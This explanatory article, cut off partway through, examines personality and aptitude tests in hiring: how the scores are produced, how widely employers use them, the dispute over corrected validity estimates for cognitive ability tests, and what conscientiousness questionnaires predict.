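# Personality and Aptitude Scores in Hiring: How Well They Predict, Whom They Disadvantage and Whom They Miss

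## How a hiring score is made and used

A pre-employment assessment is a test or exercise that employers use to help decide which job applicants to consider further. Many assessments give applicants a numerical score for a quality such as how organised they are, how quickly they reason, or how closely they resemble the people already doing the job. The US Army gave group intelligence tests to more than a million recruits during the First World War, and private companies soon adopted the idea. Today software usually delivers and scores the test, often before anyone at the employer has read the application.

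A trait score is a number that represents how much of a lasting characteristic a person has. Personnel Today's *Psychometric testing*, a guide for HR staff, divides the tests that produce these scores into those that measure maximum performance and those that assess personal qualities. In a test of maximum performance, the applicant tries to get as many right answers as possible. The usual one in hiring is the cognitive ability test, a set of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning questions, often with a time limit. Vendors tend to sell it as an aptitude test.

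Personality tests officially have no right answers. Most describe people on five dimensions, which psychologists call the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised, careful and persistent), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Some use other models, such as HEXACO, which adds a sixth dimension for honesty and humility. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025) reviewed the research on these models in *Personality and job performance* and found that conscientiousness predicts performance at work better than any other trait, which is why so many hiring tests measure it.

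### Five ways to collect the raw material

The questionnaire is the oldest kind of personality test. The Hogan Personality Inventory, for example, presents applicants with short statements about themselves and records how strongly they agree. The score is mostly a sum of the answers. For example, an applicant might rate "I finish what I start" at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and "I leave things to the last minute" at 2. Agreeing with the second statement counts against conscientiousness, so the scorer reverses the 2 to a 4 and adds the two answers to get 8 out of 10. The publisher then compares the total with those of a reference group, and the employer sees something like "higher than 70% of working adults". Some newer versions use pictures instead of statements and ask the applicant to pick the one that fits best.

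Timed tests measure reasoning under pressure. Criteria Corp's Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test, for example, has 50 questions and a 15-minute limit. Games are a newer way to measure similar qualities. The vendor pymetrics has applicants play short online games and infers their appetite for risk or speed of thought from how they play. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera with no interviewer present. HireVue is the best-known supplier, and Imperial College London's *Mastering Online Assessments in Graduate Recruitment* coaches students for HireVue interviews as well as reasoning tests. Other tools need no test session. Humantic AI infers a personality profile from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn page.

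A questionnaire or a timed test comes with a scoring key, but nobody can set in advance how many points a pause in a game or a turn of phrase in an interview should earn. *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools* (Hilliard, 2024) contrasts psychologists, who score tests with simple algebra, with computer scientists, who train a predictive model on examples. Games, recordings and text mostly need a trained model.

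### One application, step by step

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) got unusually good access to a working hiring screen, obtaining pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies.

These employers send applicants to the pymetrics site to play 12 or 16 games. The software turns their play into features, which are measured quantities that a model takes as input, such as how long the player took to react or how often they chose the riskier option. pymetrics keeps these features and reuses them if the same person applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

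A model then converts the features into one number between 0 and 1. For each client's role, pymetrics trains a model on two sets of examples. The positive examples are the gameplay features of at least 50 people who already do the job, whom selection researchers call incumbents, and the negative examples are profiles drawn at random from the pymetrics database. The closer the score is to 1, the more the applicant's gameplay resembles the incumbents' rather than the random profiles. The score reflects good work only so far as the employer chose good workers as examples, and that choice is the employer's main influence on the model.

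The score is then compared with a cutoff, which is 0.5 in the records. Applicants above it are marked "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", so an applicant with 0.49 gets the same result as one with 0.05. Some clients prefer a display in three colours or five tiers, which mostly adds distinctions among the people above the cutoff. On average, a position drew 2,404 applications and the models recommended 58.2% of its applicants. For a job with exactly those figures, about 1,400 people go forward and about 1,000 do not.

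The recruiter works from the shorter list. Bommasani and colleagues could not observe what each employer did with the recommendations, but they argue that where thousands apply, "do not recommend" amounts to rejection because no one has time to read every application.

Not every fit score comes from a model trained on incumbents. In the tools that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined, recruiters often set the weights themselves. As the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes it, the recruiter decides how much features such as being adaptable or resourceful should count, and an algorithm combines them. The arithmetic is a weighted sum:

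fit score = (weight 1 × trait score 1) + (weight 2 × trait score 2) + …

If an applicant scores 70 for adaptability and 40 for resourcefulness, equal weights of 0.5 give a fit score of 55, which fails a cutoff of 60. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 64, which passes. The result depends on how much the recruiter thinks each trait matters for the job, and the applicant will probably never learn of that opinion's effect.

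### Where people come in

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers who had volunteered, and it published the evidence in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. The employers mostly used automated tools early, before any direct contact between applicant and recruiter, for jobs that attract very large numbers of applicants and for graduate or entry-level jobs where a CV gives little information. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* had around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of the personality traits that the company thinks desirable.

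Most of the employers said their tools supported decisions made by a person, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that many were in practice letting the software decide alone. The conflict between saving time and properly considering each candidate was greatest over rejections. A recruiter who reads only the recommended applicants' files will not find the people the software wrongly turned down. Finding them would mean opening the other files, which employers bought the software to avoid.

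### What a mistake looks like in a pool of 100

Suppose an employer hired everyone in an invented pool of 100 applicants, waited a year and asked their supervisors to rate their work, and 50 turned out to perform well. The supervisor's rating is the criterion, the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Pletzer and Abrahams also cover research on other criteria, such as helpfulness to colleagues and harmful behaviour like theft or absence. A score can predict one criterion better than another.

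The validity coefficient is the correlation between the score and the criterion. It runs from -1 to 1. At 0, a high score goes with good work no more often than a low one does; at 1, the scores would line up perfectly with the ratings. Say that the score in this pool has a validity coefficient of about 0.3, and that the employer sets the cutoff so that 40 applicants pass. The selection rate, the share of applicants who pass, is then 40%. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the pool divides roughly like this:

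| | Would perform well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Not recommended | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 25 good workers in the "not recommended" row are false negatives, meaning applicants whom the screen rejects but who would have done the job well. If the employer had picked 40 applicants at random, it would have passed about 20 good workers and rejected about 30 others who were also good. With a perfect score, it would have filled all 40 places with good workers and still rejected 10, because there were more good applicants than places.

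Hiring by score gives the employer 25 good workers among the 40 hired, compared with 20 if names were drawn from a hat. It also rejects half of the applicants who could have done the job. Arguments about hiring tests often come down to which of these two results the speaker has in mind. An employer without a test would normally have a recruiter read the applications, so a fairer comparison is with how many good workers the recruiter would have missed.

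Real employers never see the whole table. They hire from the top row and can rate only those people, so they cannot tell which applicants in the bottom row were false negatives. Researchers estimating a validity coefficient have to work around the same missing data.

### Trait scores and keyword filters

Much of the public complaint about automated hiring is about software that searches résumés for particular words, not about personality or aptitude scores. Both functions are often part of the same product, the applicant tracking system, which is the database where an employer stores and sorts applications. A keyword filter checks whether a résumé contains terms such as "forklift licence" or "Python". It does not estimate the applicant's character or ability, and an applicant it wrongly rejects can often fix the problem by rewording the résumé, which would not change a low score for conscientiousness.

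The yes-or-no questions that recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, are simpler still. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, since the software only applies a fixed rule without assessing the person. In *Here's how recruiters are actually using AI in hiring*, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK membership body for companies that recruit graduates, likewise separates keyword matching from the use of AI to make recruitment decisions.

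Tools that read the same input can use different techniques. Humantic AI and a keyword filter can both read a résumé, but only Humantic AI returns a personality profile. Tools that rank résumés by "competencies" fall somewhere in between, depending largely on whether the vendor presents the ranking as a summary of the document or as a measure of the person. Evidence about trait scores does not necessarily apply to résumé software, or vice versa. Bommasani and colleagues warn that their results from games may not hold for résumé screening.

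### How common scoring is

The best recent figures on employers in general come from the CIPD, the UK professional body for HR staff. Its *Resourcing and talent planning report 2024* (2024), produced with support from the recruitment firm Omni RMS, surveyed 1,016 HR professionals across all sectors. Some 61% said their organisation used some kind of test or assessment to select people, which could include work samples as well as trait scores. Fewer than one in five used personality questionnaires, and around a quarter used online tests. The *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), also produced with Omni RMS, reports small growth in online tests but still calls the adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited".

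Graduate recruiters test much more. The ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) reports answers from 124 employers and also asked whether software, people or both handle each method.

| Method | Employers using it | Software alone | Both | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video interview | 52% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Behaviour, preference or values assessment | 51% | 27% | 30% | 43% |
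| CV screening | 44% | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| Numerical reasoning test | 40% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Game-based assessment | 15% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The last three columns are shares of the employers that use each method. Fewer than 20 companies use games, so the split there is rough. Half of all the employers in the table use recorded interviews, but in nearly three-quarters of cases a person judges the recording. Software works alone most often on reasoning tests. These employers are also under heavy pressure to cut applicant numbers early. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) puts the average at 140 applications for each graduate vacancy.

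American figures are less specific. SHRM (2022), the US society for HR professionals, surveyed 1,688 of them and found that 56% of employers used pre-employment assessments, but the question covered tests of knowledge and skills, so a typing or coding test would count. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture as finding that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. That figure includes résumé filters, so it can't be used to estimate how many employers score personality or reasoning.

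Surveys about "AI in hiring" are even less useful. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that nearly eight in ten Irish employers in a survey by the hiring platform IrishJobs used AI in recruitment, but their most common use was writing and publishing job adverts. Only 13% used it to conduct interviews.

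## How predictive validity is measured, and why the estimates fell

Psychologists who study hiring tests use statistical corrections to make up for the missing data on rejected applicants. For almost 25 years, the corrected figures put the validity of cognitive ability tests for predicting job performance at 0.51, about as high as anything an employer can use. In 2022, a re-examination of the corrections cut that to 0.31. A later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) put it at 0.22 for research done in this century. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the drop is real.

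### From a raw correlation to an operational validity

Researchers collect the data in two ways. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings. In a predictive study, they test applicants and collect ratings after the new recruits have been in the job for a while. Most research is concurrent. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that set off the current dispute, reports concurrent shares ranging from 74% to 98% across seven sets of earlier studies.

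Either design produces an observed correlation between score and rating. Say it is 0.25. As an estimate of how well the test would sort real applicants, that is too low, partly because ratings are noisy. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and no test can predict the part of a rating that depends on who filled in the form. Researchers call the level of agreement between raters the reliability of the criterion. Dividing by its square root estimates what the correlation would be if the noise were gone:

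corrected r = observed r / √reliability

With a reliability of 0.60, the square root is 0.775, so the correction raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.775, or 0.32. Many meta-analysts have no reliability figure for their own studies and borrow an average from elsewhere, usually 0.52 or 0.60. Correcting with 0.52 raises every correlation by 39%, and correcting with 0.60 raises it by 29%. Sackett and colleagues replace borrowed figures with 0.60, the more cautious of the two.

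Range restriction also lowers the observed figure. Suppose an employer hires only people who score above 70. A study of its staff can compare an 85 with a 75 but has no 40s to look at, so the test seems to matter less than it did among the applicants. To undo this, researchers need a ratio called U: the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the applicants' scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of the people hired. The formula starts from the r that they have already corrected for reliability:

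r_c = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If test scores vary as much among the people hired as among the applicants, U is 1 and the estimate does not change. Suppose two employers each hire half of their applicants. Employer A hires the half with the highest test scores. The spread of scores among its staff is then 0.60 of the spread among applicants, so U is 1 / 0.60, or 1.67. Employer B hires by informal interview and tests its staff later, for the study.

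| | Employer A (hired on the test) | Employer B (hired by interview) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed r | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After correcting for reliability of 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| U | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| After correcting for range restriction | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The raw result is the same in both columns, and the final figures differ by almost half. Employer B's U is small because its interview only partly picks out people with high test scores. Sackett and colleagues give the calculation in two steps, which reduce to one:

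spread of test scores among the people hired = √(1 − r_zx²(1 − s²))

Here r_zx is the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used to hire, and s is the fraction of the spread on that other measure that remains after hiring. Ability scores correlate about 0.38 with informal interviews, and hiring the top half leaves an s of 0.60, so the test scores of Employer B's staff keep 95% of the spread among applicants. Even a correlation of 0.50, about the highest that Sackett and colleagues found between two different hiring methods, would leave 92%.

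### Where 0.51 came from

The figure of 0.51 became famous through Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of 19 ways of choosing staff. They took it from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test that US employment offices gave to job seekers. Over several decades the US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of the battery. In most, it tested people already in the job, and in the rest it tested applicants but did not show the employer their scores.

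Hunter analysed the 515 earlier studies, and Schmidt and Hunter used the result for jobs of medium complexity. The observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it another 42%, to 0.51.

That last step needed a value for U, but the studies had no data on applicant pools. Hunter therefore pooled the incumbents from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores as the spread for each job's applicants. This gave a U of about 1.5. In 1989 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected that the pool resembled the national workforce, which is likely to be more varied than the applicants for any particular job.

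Sackett and colleagues add that a U of 1.5 is hardly possible in studies of this kind. None of the employers had seen the GATB scores, so all were in Employer B's position. To reach 1.5, they would have had to hire on something that correlated at least 0.80 with the GATB and turn away most applicants. A few may have done so by using another ability test, but it is hard to believe that nearly all did.

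### Large corrections applied to the wrong studies

Other meta-analysts had actual values of U, but from only a few studies. Calculating U directly requires the applicants' scores, which normally come from predictive studies, where the employer has often used the test to hire. Meta-analysts usually averaged the U values from those few studies and applied the average to every study in their collection, though most of the studies were concurrent and had little range restriction to correct.

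A 2003 meta-analysis of European ability tests by Salgado and colleagues shows the effect. They had a U for 20 of their 120 validity studies, with an average of 1.61. Correcting all the studies for reliability and range raised the validity from 0.29 to 0.62, even though 78% of them had tested current employees. The same corrections raised the validity from 0.22 to 0.48 in a British meta-analysis with a U of 1.67.

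Some of the U values were guesses. If a company hires half its applicants, a formula converts that rate into a U of 1.67, assuming that the company hired on the test alone and that everybody accepted the offer. Sackett and colleagues tested this kind of conversion on the SAT, the US college admissions test, using data from 174 colleges. On average the colleges made offers to 62% of applicants, which the formula converts into a U of 1.54. The real figure, calculated from the scores of applicants and enrolled students, was 1.2. In the European study, about half of the values came from hiring rates. In a meta-analysis of interviews, the researchers assumed that employers in the concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants, although the predictive studies suggested a rate of about 50%.

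Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used these methods in their own research and taught them to their students. Under their replacement rule, they apply a U to a group of studies only when they find a trustworthy one for that group. Otherwise they correct only for reliability and accept a slight underestimate. For ability tests, this produced estimates of 0.32 for the older GATB studies, 0.27 for 264 later ones, 0.40 for the European data and 0.28 for the British data. The average, weighted by sample size, is 0.31.

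### Objections to the smaller correction

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that range restriction can be large in concurrent studies too, for example when an employer that chose its staff with one ability test is now trying out another. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they favour a correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that such conditions are too rare to make up most of the studies in a meta-analysis. Published studies seldom report how the employees got their jobs, so neither side can settle the disagreement by counting such cases.

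The dispute widened in 2023, when the journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* published a further article by Sackett's team and responses from other researchers. Several critics argued that predictive and concurrent studies have about the same amount of range restriction, since their raw correlations are about the same. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a 1980 analysis that found correlations of 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If hiring on the test had narrowed the range of scores in predictive studies, their correlation should have been lower.

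In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that the 1980 analysis mixed predictive studies in which the employer used the test to hire with those in which it did not. A 1984 meta-analysis that separated them found an average validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 where it used the test. Their argument requires this order, but the gap is modest. By the formula, a U of only about 1.34 would raise 0.26 to 0.34, and the studies may also have differed in other ways.

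Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for reasoning ability even when they give no test, because education and interviews both reflect it, and that people drift towards work that suits their ability. People in any one job are therefore more alike in ability than the population at large. This is probably true, but much of the sorting happens before anyone applies. An employer needs to know the validity among its own applicants, and if they are already alike, their spread is smaller and so is U. Sackett and Ostgaard had earlier found that applicant pools for particular jobs vary about 10% less than the workforce as a whole.

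Kulikowski also argues that 0.51 and 0.31 are not directly comparable, because the older figure, 0.51, covers only jobs of medium complexity and ability tests predict better in more complex jobs. This difference in coverage explains little of the gap for the older GATB studies, where the raw correlation was 0.28 in medium-complexity jobs and 0.25 in all jobs together.

Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's U on the ground that the GATB was a career guidance tool. Employment offices used it to steer unemployed people towards a wide range of jobs, so the workforce was the applicant pool. This may justify 0.51 for the employment offices' purpose. It does not tell a company how well a test will predict performance among its own applicants, and Cucina and Hayes accept that validity may be lower in that group when the criterion is a supervisor's rating.

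The best evidence on the size of U comes from the GATB itself. Sackett and colleagues had the raw data from the later studies, which cover about 38,000 people, as many as the older set. They repeated Hunter's method, allowed for the 10% difference between workforce and applicants, and found that scores in the estimated applicant pool varied only 6% more than incumbents' scores. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) had gone back to the technical reports behind the older studies and found less range restriction than Hunter had. With the same allowance, their figure corresponds to a U of about 1.16, which would raise 0.32 to 0.37 in the worked example.

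The 0.31 estimate may be slightly low, as the researchers who calculated it say, but 0.51 is hard to defend as a figure for ordinary employers. Nobody has explained why the range of scores would have been so much more restricted in the older studies than in the later ones.

In *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (2024), Oh and Le defend a much higher estimate of 0.88 for highly complex jobs, corrected from an observed correlation of 0.23. They argue that employers filling such jobs reject most applicants, so the restriction is severe, and that sceptics have never shown the inputs to be wrong. But indirect restriction, the kind that Employer B's interview causes, is hard to correct without knowing what the employer hired on. The usual method, Case IV, assumes that once a person's standing on the tested ability is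 known, nothing else the employer considered helps predict performance. *Revisiting Case IV* describes this assumption as untestable. It would not hold if the employer also took experience or drive into account.

### Raw correlations have fallen too

The argument about U is about how to interpret old data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The observed correlation is 0.16, which rises to 0.22 after correcting all the studies for reliability and the predictive ones for range restriction. An earlier conference version gave 0.23.

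A smaller correction can't account for this drop, because the uncorrected average is also lower, at 0.16, compared with 0.25 in the older GATB studies and 0.21 in the later ones. Sackett, who worked on both projects, suspects that what counts as good performance has changed. The old studies were mostly of manufacturing jobs, where supervisors could judge the quantity and quality of output. Many jobs now depend more on teamwork and dealing with people, which ability tests predict less well, so ability accounts for a smaller part of what supervisors rate.

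Cucina and Hayes find this odd because jobs have become more complex, which should make ability tests more useful. Sackett and colleagues reply that interpersonal demands have also grown. No study cited in the exchange measures both trends in the same jobs, so the explanation remains a guess.

Another concern was publication bias in the database. Many recent researchers measure ability only to show that a newer test adds to it, and they might be more likely to publish when ability predicts poorly. Sackett and colleagues checked this by splitting the studies into those that found a newer test added to ability, those that tested for this but did not find it, and those that did not test for it. The validity of ability was much the same in all three groups, though they described the check as preliminary.

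Another meta-analysis, Steel and Fariborzi's *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, tracks both range restriction and validity over time. According to a blog post about their work, Progress Focused's *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024), the correlation between IQ scores and work performance may now be as low as 0.16. The post attributes part of the drop to earlier researchers using national norms instead of data on real applicants, the same fault the National Academy's committee had found in Hunter's analysis.

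### How the methods compare

Revising the corrections also changed the order of the methods. In this table, the new top five come from a summary by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), and the rest come from the 2022 paper. All the figures are operational validities for overall job performance.

| Method | What the applicant does | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers the same planned questions as every other applicant | 0.42 |
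| Job knowledge test | Answers questions about the work itself | 0.40 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | Reports on past experience, with points set by how well each answer has predicted performance | 0.38 |
| Work sample | Carries out a task from the job | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | Solves reasoning problems | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | Answers questions on honesty and rule-breaking | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre | Works through a set of simulated job exercises | 0.29 |
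| Situational judgement test | Picks a response to a described work problem | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | Rates statements about being organised and careful | 0.19 |
| Unstructured interview | Has a conversation that varies with the interviewer | 0.19 |

Schmidt and Hunter estimated the validity of both structured interviews and ability tests at 0.51. Structured interviews now have the higher estimate, but it rests on much less evidence. Kulikowski counts 105 studies with 7,864 people for structured interviews and 884 studies with 88,894 people for ability tests. The validity of structured interviews also varies widely between settings. The standard deviation between studies is 0.19, which puts the middle 80% of settings between 0.18 and 0.66. An employer that writes poor questions or doesn't train its interviewers can expect to be near the bottom of that range. The validity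 of ability tests varies less, and the spread in the recent studies implies a range of roughly 0.08 to 0.36.

The methods near the top of the ranking are also hard to use with a large pool of applicants. A structured interview takes a trained person's time for each applicant. Job knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already know the job, so they are little help in choosing school leavers or graduates. Kulikowski gives the example of a manager in a small company who reads that structured interviews are best and then has to write, test and conduct one, while ready-made ability tests are available. The ranking does not mean that an employer with 10,000 applicants should interview them all, and that employer will probably keep using a test with a validity between 0.2 and 0.3.

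These estimates allow a rough comparison with human judgement. Unstructured interviews, which many managers would use if left to themselves, have a validity of 0.19, well below the 0.31 for ability tests. The tests' advantage shrinks to almost nothing with the 0.22 from this century's studies. But nobody has updated the interview figure in the same way, so the 0.19 and 0.22 come from different periods. A recruiter who skims a CV for a few seconds has less to go on than an interviewer and may do worse.

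Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, thinks researchers should stop searching for a single best predictor, because employers almost never choose staff on one score and several valid measures together usually predict better than any of them alone. Sackett's team calculated how much validity a set of six methods loses when an employer leaves out the ability test. On the old estimates, validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46, but on the new ones it fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, examine what this means for employers who are also concerned about diversity.

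Murphy's argument fits the final choice better than the first screen. Murphy concedes that one very low score can be enough to reject an applicant, and an early cutoff makes rejection on a single score routine. Applicants below the cutoff never reach the interview or the work sample, so the extra validity of the full set doesn't help them. The relevant figure for them is the validity of the one score the software used.

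### What a supervisor's rating leaves out

All of these numbers describe how well a method predicts a supervisor's opinion. Cucina and Hayes argue that this is the weak point in the whole exercise, and that ability tests look poor mainly because ratings are a poor measure of work. They draw on a 2003 meta-analysis of reasoning tests that compared three criteria: ratings, scores in training, and work simulations, in which employees carry out imitation versions of their tasks. These are the raw correlations:

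| Type of reasoning test | Supervisors' ratings | Training | Work simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Quantitative | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Verbal | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Logic-based | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In every row, the test predicts the simulation at least twice as well as it predicts the rating. The ratings correlate only about 0.20 with either of the other measures, so supervisors are mostly noticing something other than the skill that the simulations measure. Project A, a large US Army study, found a similar pattern. General ability predicted a measure of soldiers' core technical proficiency at 0.43 before any correction and 0.63 after correcting for range restriction. It predicted ratings from supervisors and peers at only 0.15, even after the same correction.

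Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings may miss important things and that ability probably matters more for learning a job and for its technical side. They defend ratings mainly on practical grounds. Most of the evidence on every hiring method uses ratings, including the evidence behind the old 0.51, so they are the only common basis for comparing methods. They also distinguish maximum from typical performance. A soldier who has to repair a radio in front of an examiner is probably trying hard, whereas a rating is supposed to cover months of ordinary days, when effort varies. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the difference is so clear, because researchers often tell participants that the results are for research only, which gives them little reason to do their best.

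The best measure of performance depends partly on the job. An employer may care most about whether an aircraft mechanic's repairs are right, in which case simulation results are the better guide. Much of what a care worker or team leader does well would never show up in a timed exercise.

Correcting for reliability does not repair a faulty criterion, because it adjusts for disagreement between raters but not for errors they share. If two supervisors both overlook a quiet employee who does excellent work, their ratings agree, the reliability looks good, and the employee is counted as mediocre in the study. Cucina and Hayes list other reasons ratings go wrong, including how much of the work the supervisor sees, office politics, and badly designed rating forms.

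Researchers now also dispute the size of the reliability correction. In 2024 Foster and colleagues proposed that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects the person being rated. That would make the reliability 0.25 and raise the observed correlation of 0.25 in the worked example to 0.50 without any range correction. Oh and Le reject the proposal because meta-analyses put the agreement between raters at 0.50 to 0.60. They also point out that Foster and colleagues square the observed correlation and multiply the result by four, so a test with an observed correlation of 0.60 would account for an impossible 144% of the relevant differences between employees.

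A test's measured validity also depends on what the employer counts as good work. Murphy describes two organisations with identical jobs, where one cares mostly about individual output and the other puts more emphasis on helping colleagues. An ability test deserves more weight in the first, and a measure of conscientiousness in the second. A test publisher's average validity combines results from employers with different ideas of a good worker, so a company whose own idea is unusual will get a different figure.

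## Personality questionnaires: what they predict and how applicants answer them

By the revised estimates, a conscientiousness questionnaire has a validity of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for a cognitive ability test. Almost all the research behind such figures tested current employees, who had much less to gain than applicants from flattering themselves. Psychologists disagree about how much of the validity remains when applicants answer the questionnaires.

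### Turning answers into trait scores

Most questionnaires ask applicants to rate statements about themselves and then add up the ratings, which makes the best answer easy to spot. Someone applying for a warehouse job can tell that they should agree with "I finish what I start". Some publishers instead use a forced-choice format, in which applicants choose between statements that sound about equally good. For example, they might have to pick which of "I finish what I start", "I make time for other people" and "I speak up in meetings" is most like them and which is least.

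The simplest way to score the block is to give 2 points to the trait behind the "most like me" statement, 0 to the trait behind the "least like me" statement, and 1 to the remaining trait. After ten blocks, every applicant has 30 points divided among conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. A person who is unusually organised, kind and outgoing can score 10 on each trait, and so can a person who is none of these. The scores show which trait is strongest within one person, but they are nearly useless for comparing applicants, which is what an employer wants to do.

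Newer tests use a statistical model to make the comparison possible. From a trial sample, the publisher estimates how attractive each statement is to people in general, and how much more it attracts people who are high on its trait. The model then assumes that an applicant picks the statement with the strongest pull:

pull = general appeal + (weight × applicant's trait level) + chance

The software estimates the trait levels that best explain all of an applicant's choices together. If "I speak up in meetings" has little general appeal and an applicant keeps choosing it over more flattering statements, the software gives a high estimate of extraversion. The result is accurate only if the publisher's estimates are, and a statement that volunteers find mildly appealing may appeal much more to people whose answers could affect whether they get a job.

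### What each trait predicts

The modern case for personality tests dates from 1991, when Barrick and Mount published a meta-analysis that sorted the existing research by Big Five trait. Salgado (1997) and Hurtz and Donovan (2000) published similar meta-analyses. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than 550,000 people. The first three columns of figures in this table show raw correlations with job performance. The last shows corrected correlations with performance of every kind, including at school and university.

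| Trait | Barrick and Mount | Salgado | Hurtz and Donovan | Zell and Lesick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Openness | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Zell and Lesick report correlations with job performance of 0.20 for conscientiousness, -0.15 for neuroticism and 0.14 for extraversion. The correlation with educational results is 0.28 for conscientiousness and close to zero for the other two. In the invented pool of 100 applicants from which 40 pass, about 23 of the 40 would be good workers if the test had a validity of 0.20, compared with 25 at a validity of 0.30 and 20 in a random draw.

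Questionnaires written for the workplace predict job performance somewhat better than general ones. The same person may be careful at work and careless at home, and a question that does not mention work mixes the two. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) reanalysed 113 correlations, the largest collection for this trait. The raw average was 0.15 for general questionnaires and 0.19 for those that ask about behaviour at work. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raises these to 0.19 and 0.25, and the corrected figure for general questionnaires matches the one for conscientiousness in the revised ranking. Results for the work-specific questionnaires also varied much less from study to study.

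A review of the *consequences of adding context in personality assessment* found that completely rewriting the statements to be about work is most effective. Adding "at work" to each statement is next best, and telling people at the start to think about themselves at work is least effective.

All of these averages are probably too high, because researchers tend not to publish weak results. Kepes and McDaniel found that correlations averaged 0.19 in journal articles and 0.12 in other sources, such as unpublished reports. Small studies, whose results vary more by chance, also gave higher figures than large ones. The average was 0.07 for the four largest samples, 0.13 for the 28 largest and 0.16 for all 113. Statistical methods that estimate the missing results lowered the overall average to 0.12 or 0.13, and Kepes and McDaniel put the typical overestimate at around 30%. The averages for work-specific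 questionnaires were less inflated as a group, though not in the journal articles.

In the research that Pletzer and Abrahams reviewed, personality traits explain more of the difference between people in harmful behaviour than in helpfulness, and least in how well people do their core tasks. They also found that HEXACO, which adds honesty and humility, explains more than the Big Five do. An employer worried about theft therefore has a better reason to use a personality questionnaire than one that wants faster or more accurate work.

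### The critics of 2007 and the replies

In 1965 two psychologists, Guion and Gottier, reviewed 12 years of studies and concluded that they could not in good conscience recommend personality tests for most hiring. Their view prevailed until the meta-analyses of 1991. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (2007), Morgeson, Campion and colleagues argued that the evidence had not improved since 1965. Five of the six researchers had edited one of the field's two leading journals, and their article grew out of a panel discussion they held in 2004.

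Neal Schmitt, one of the editors, compared the uncorrected figures. The average validity in the 1965 review was 0.09, and the highest that Barrick and Mount found for any trait was 0.13. The main change was that researchers had begun to correct the figures. Some also corrected for errors in the personality test itself, which estimates how well an error-free test would predict, but employers have to make decisions with imperfect tests. The critics accepted, in principle, the correction for noise in supervisors' ratings.

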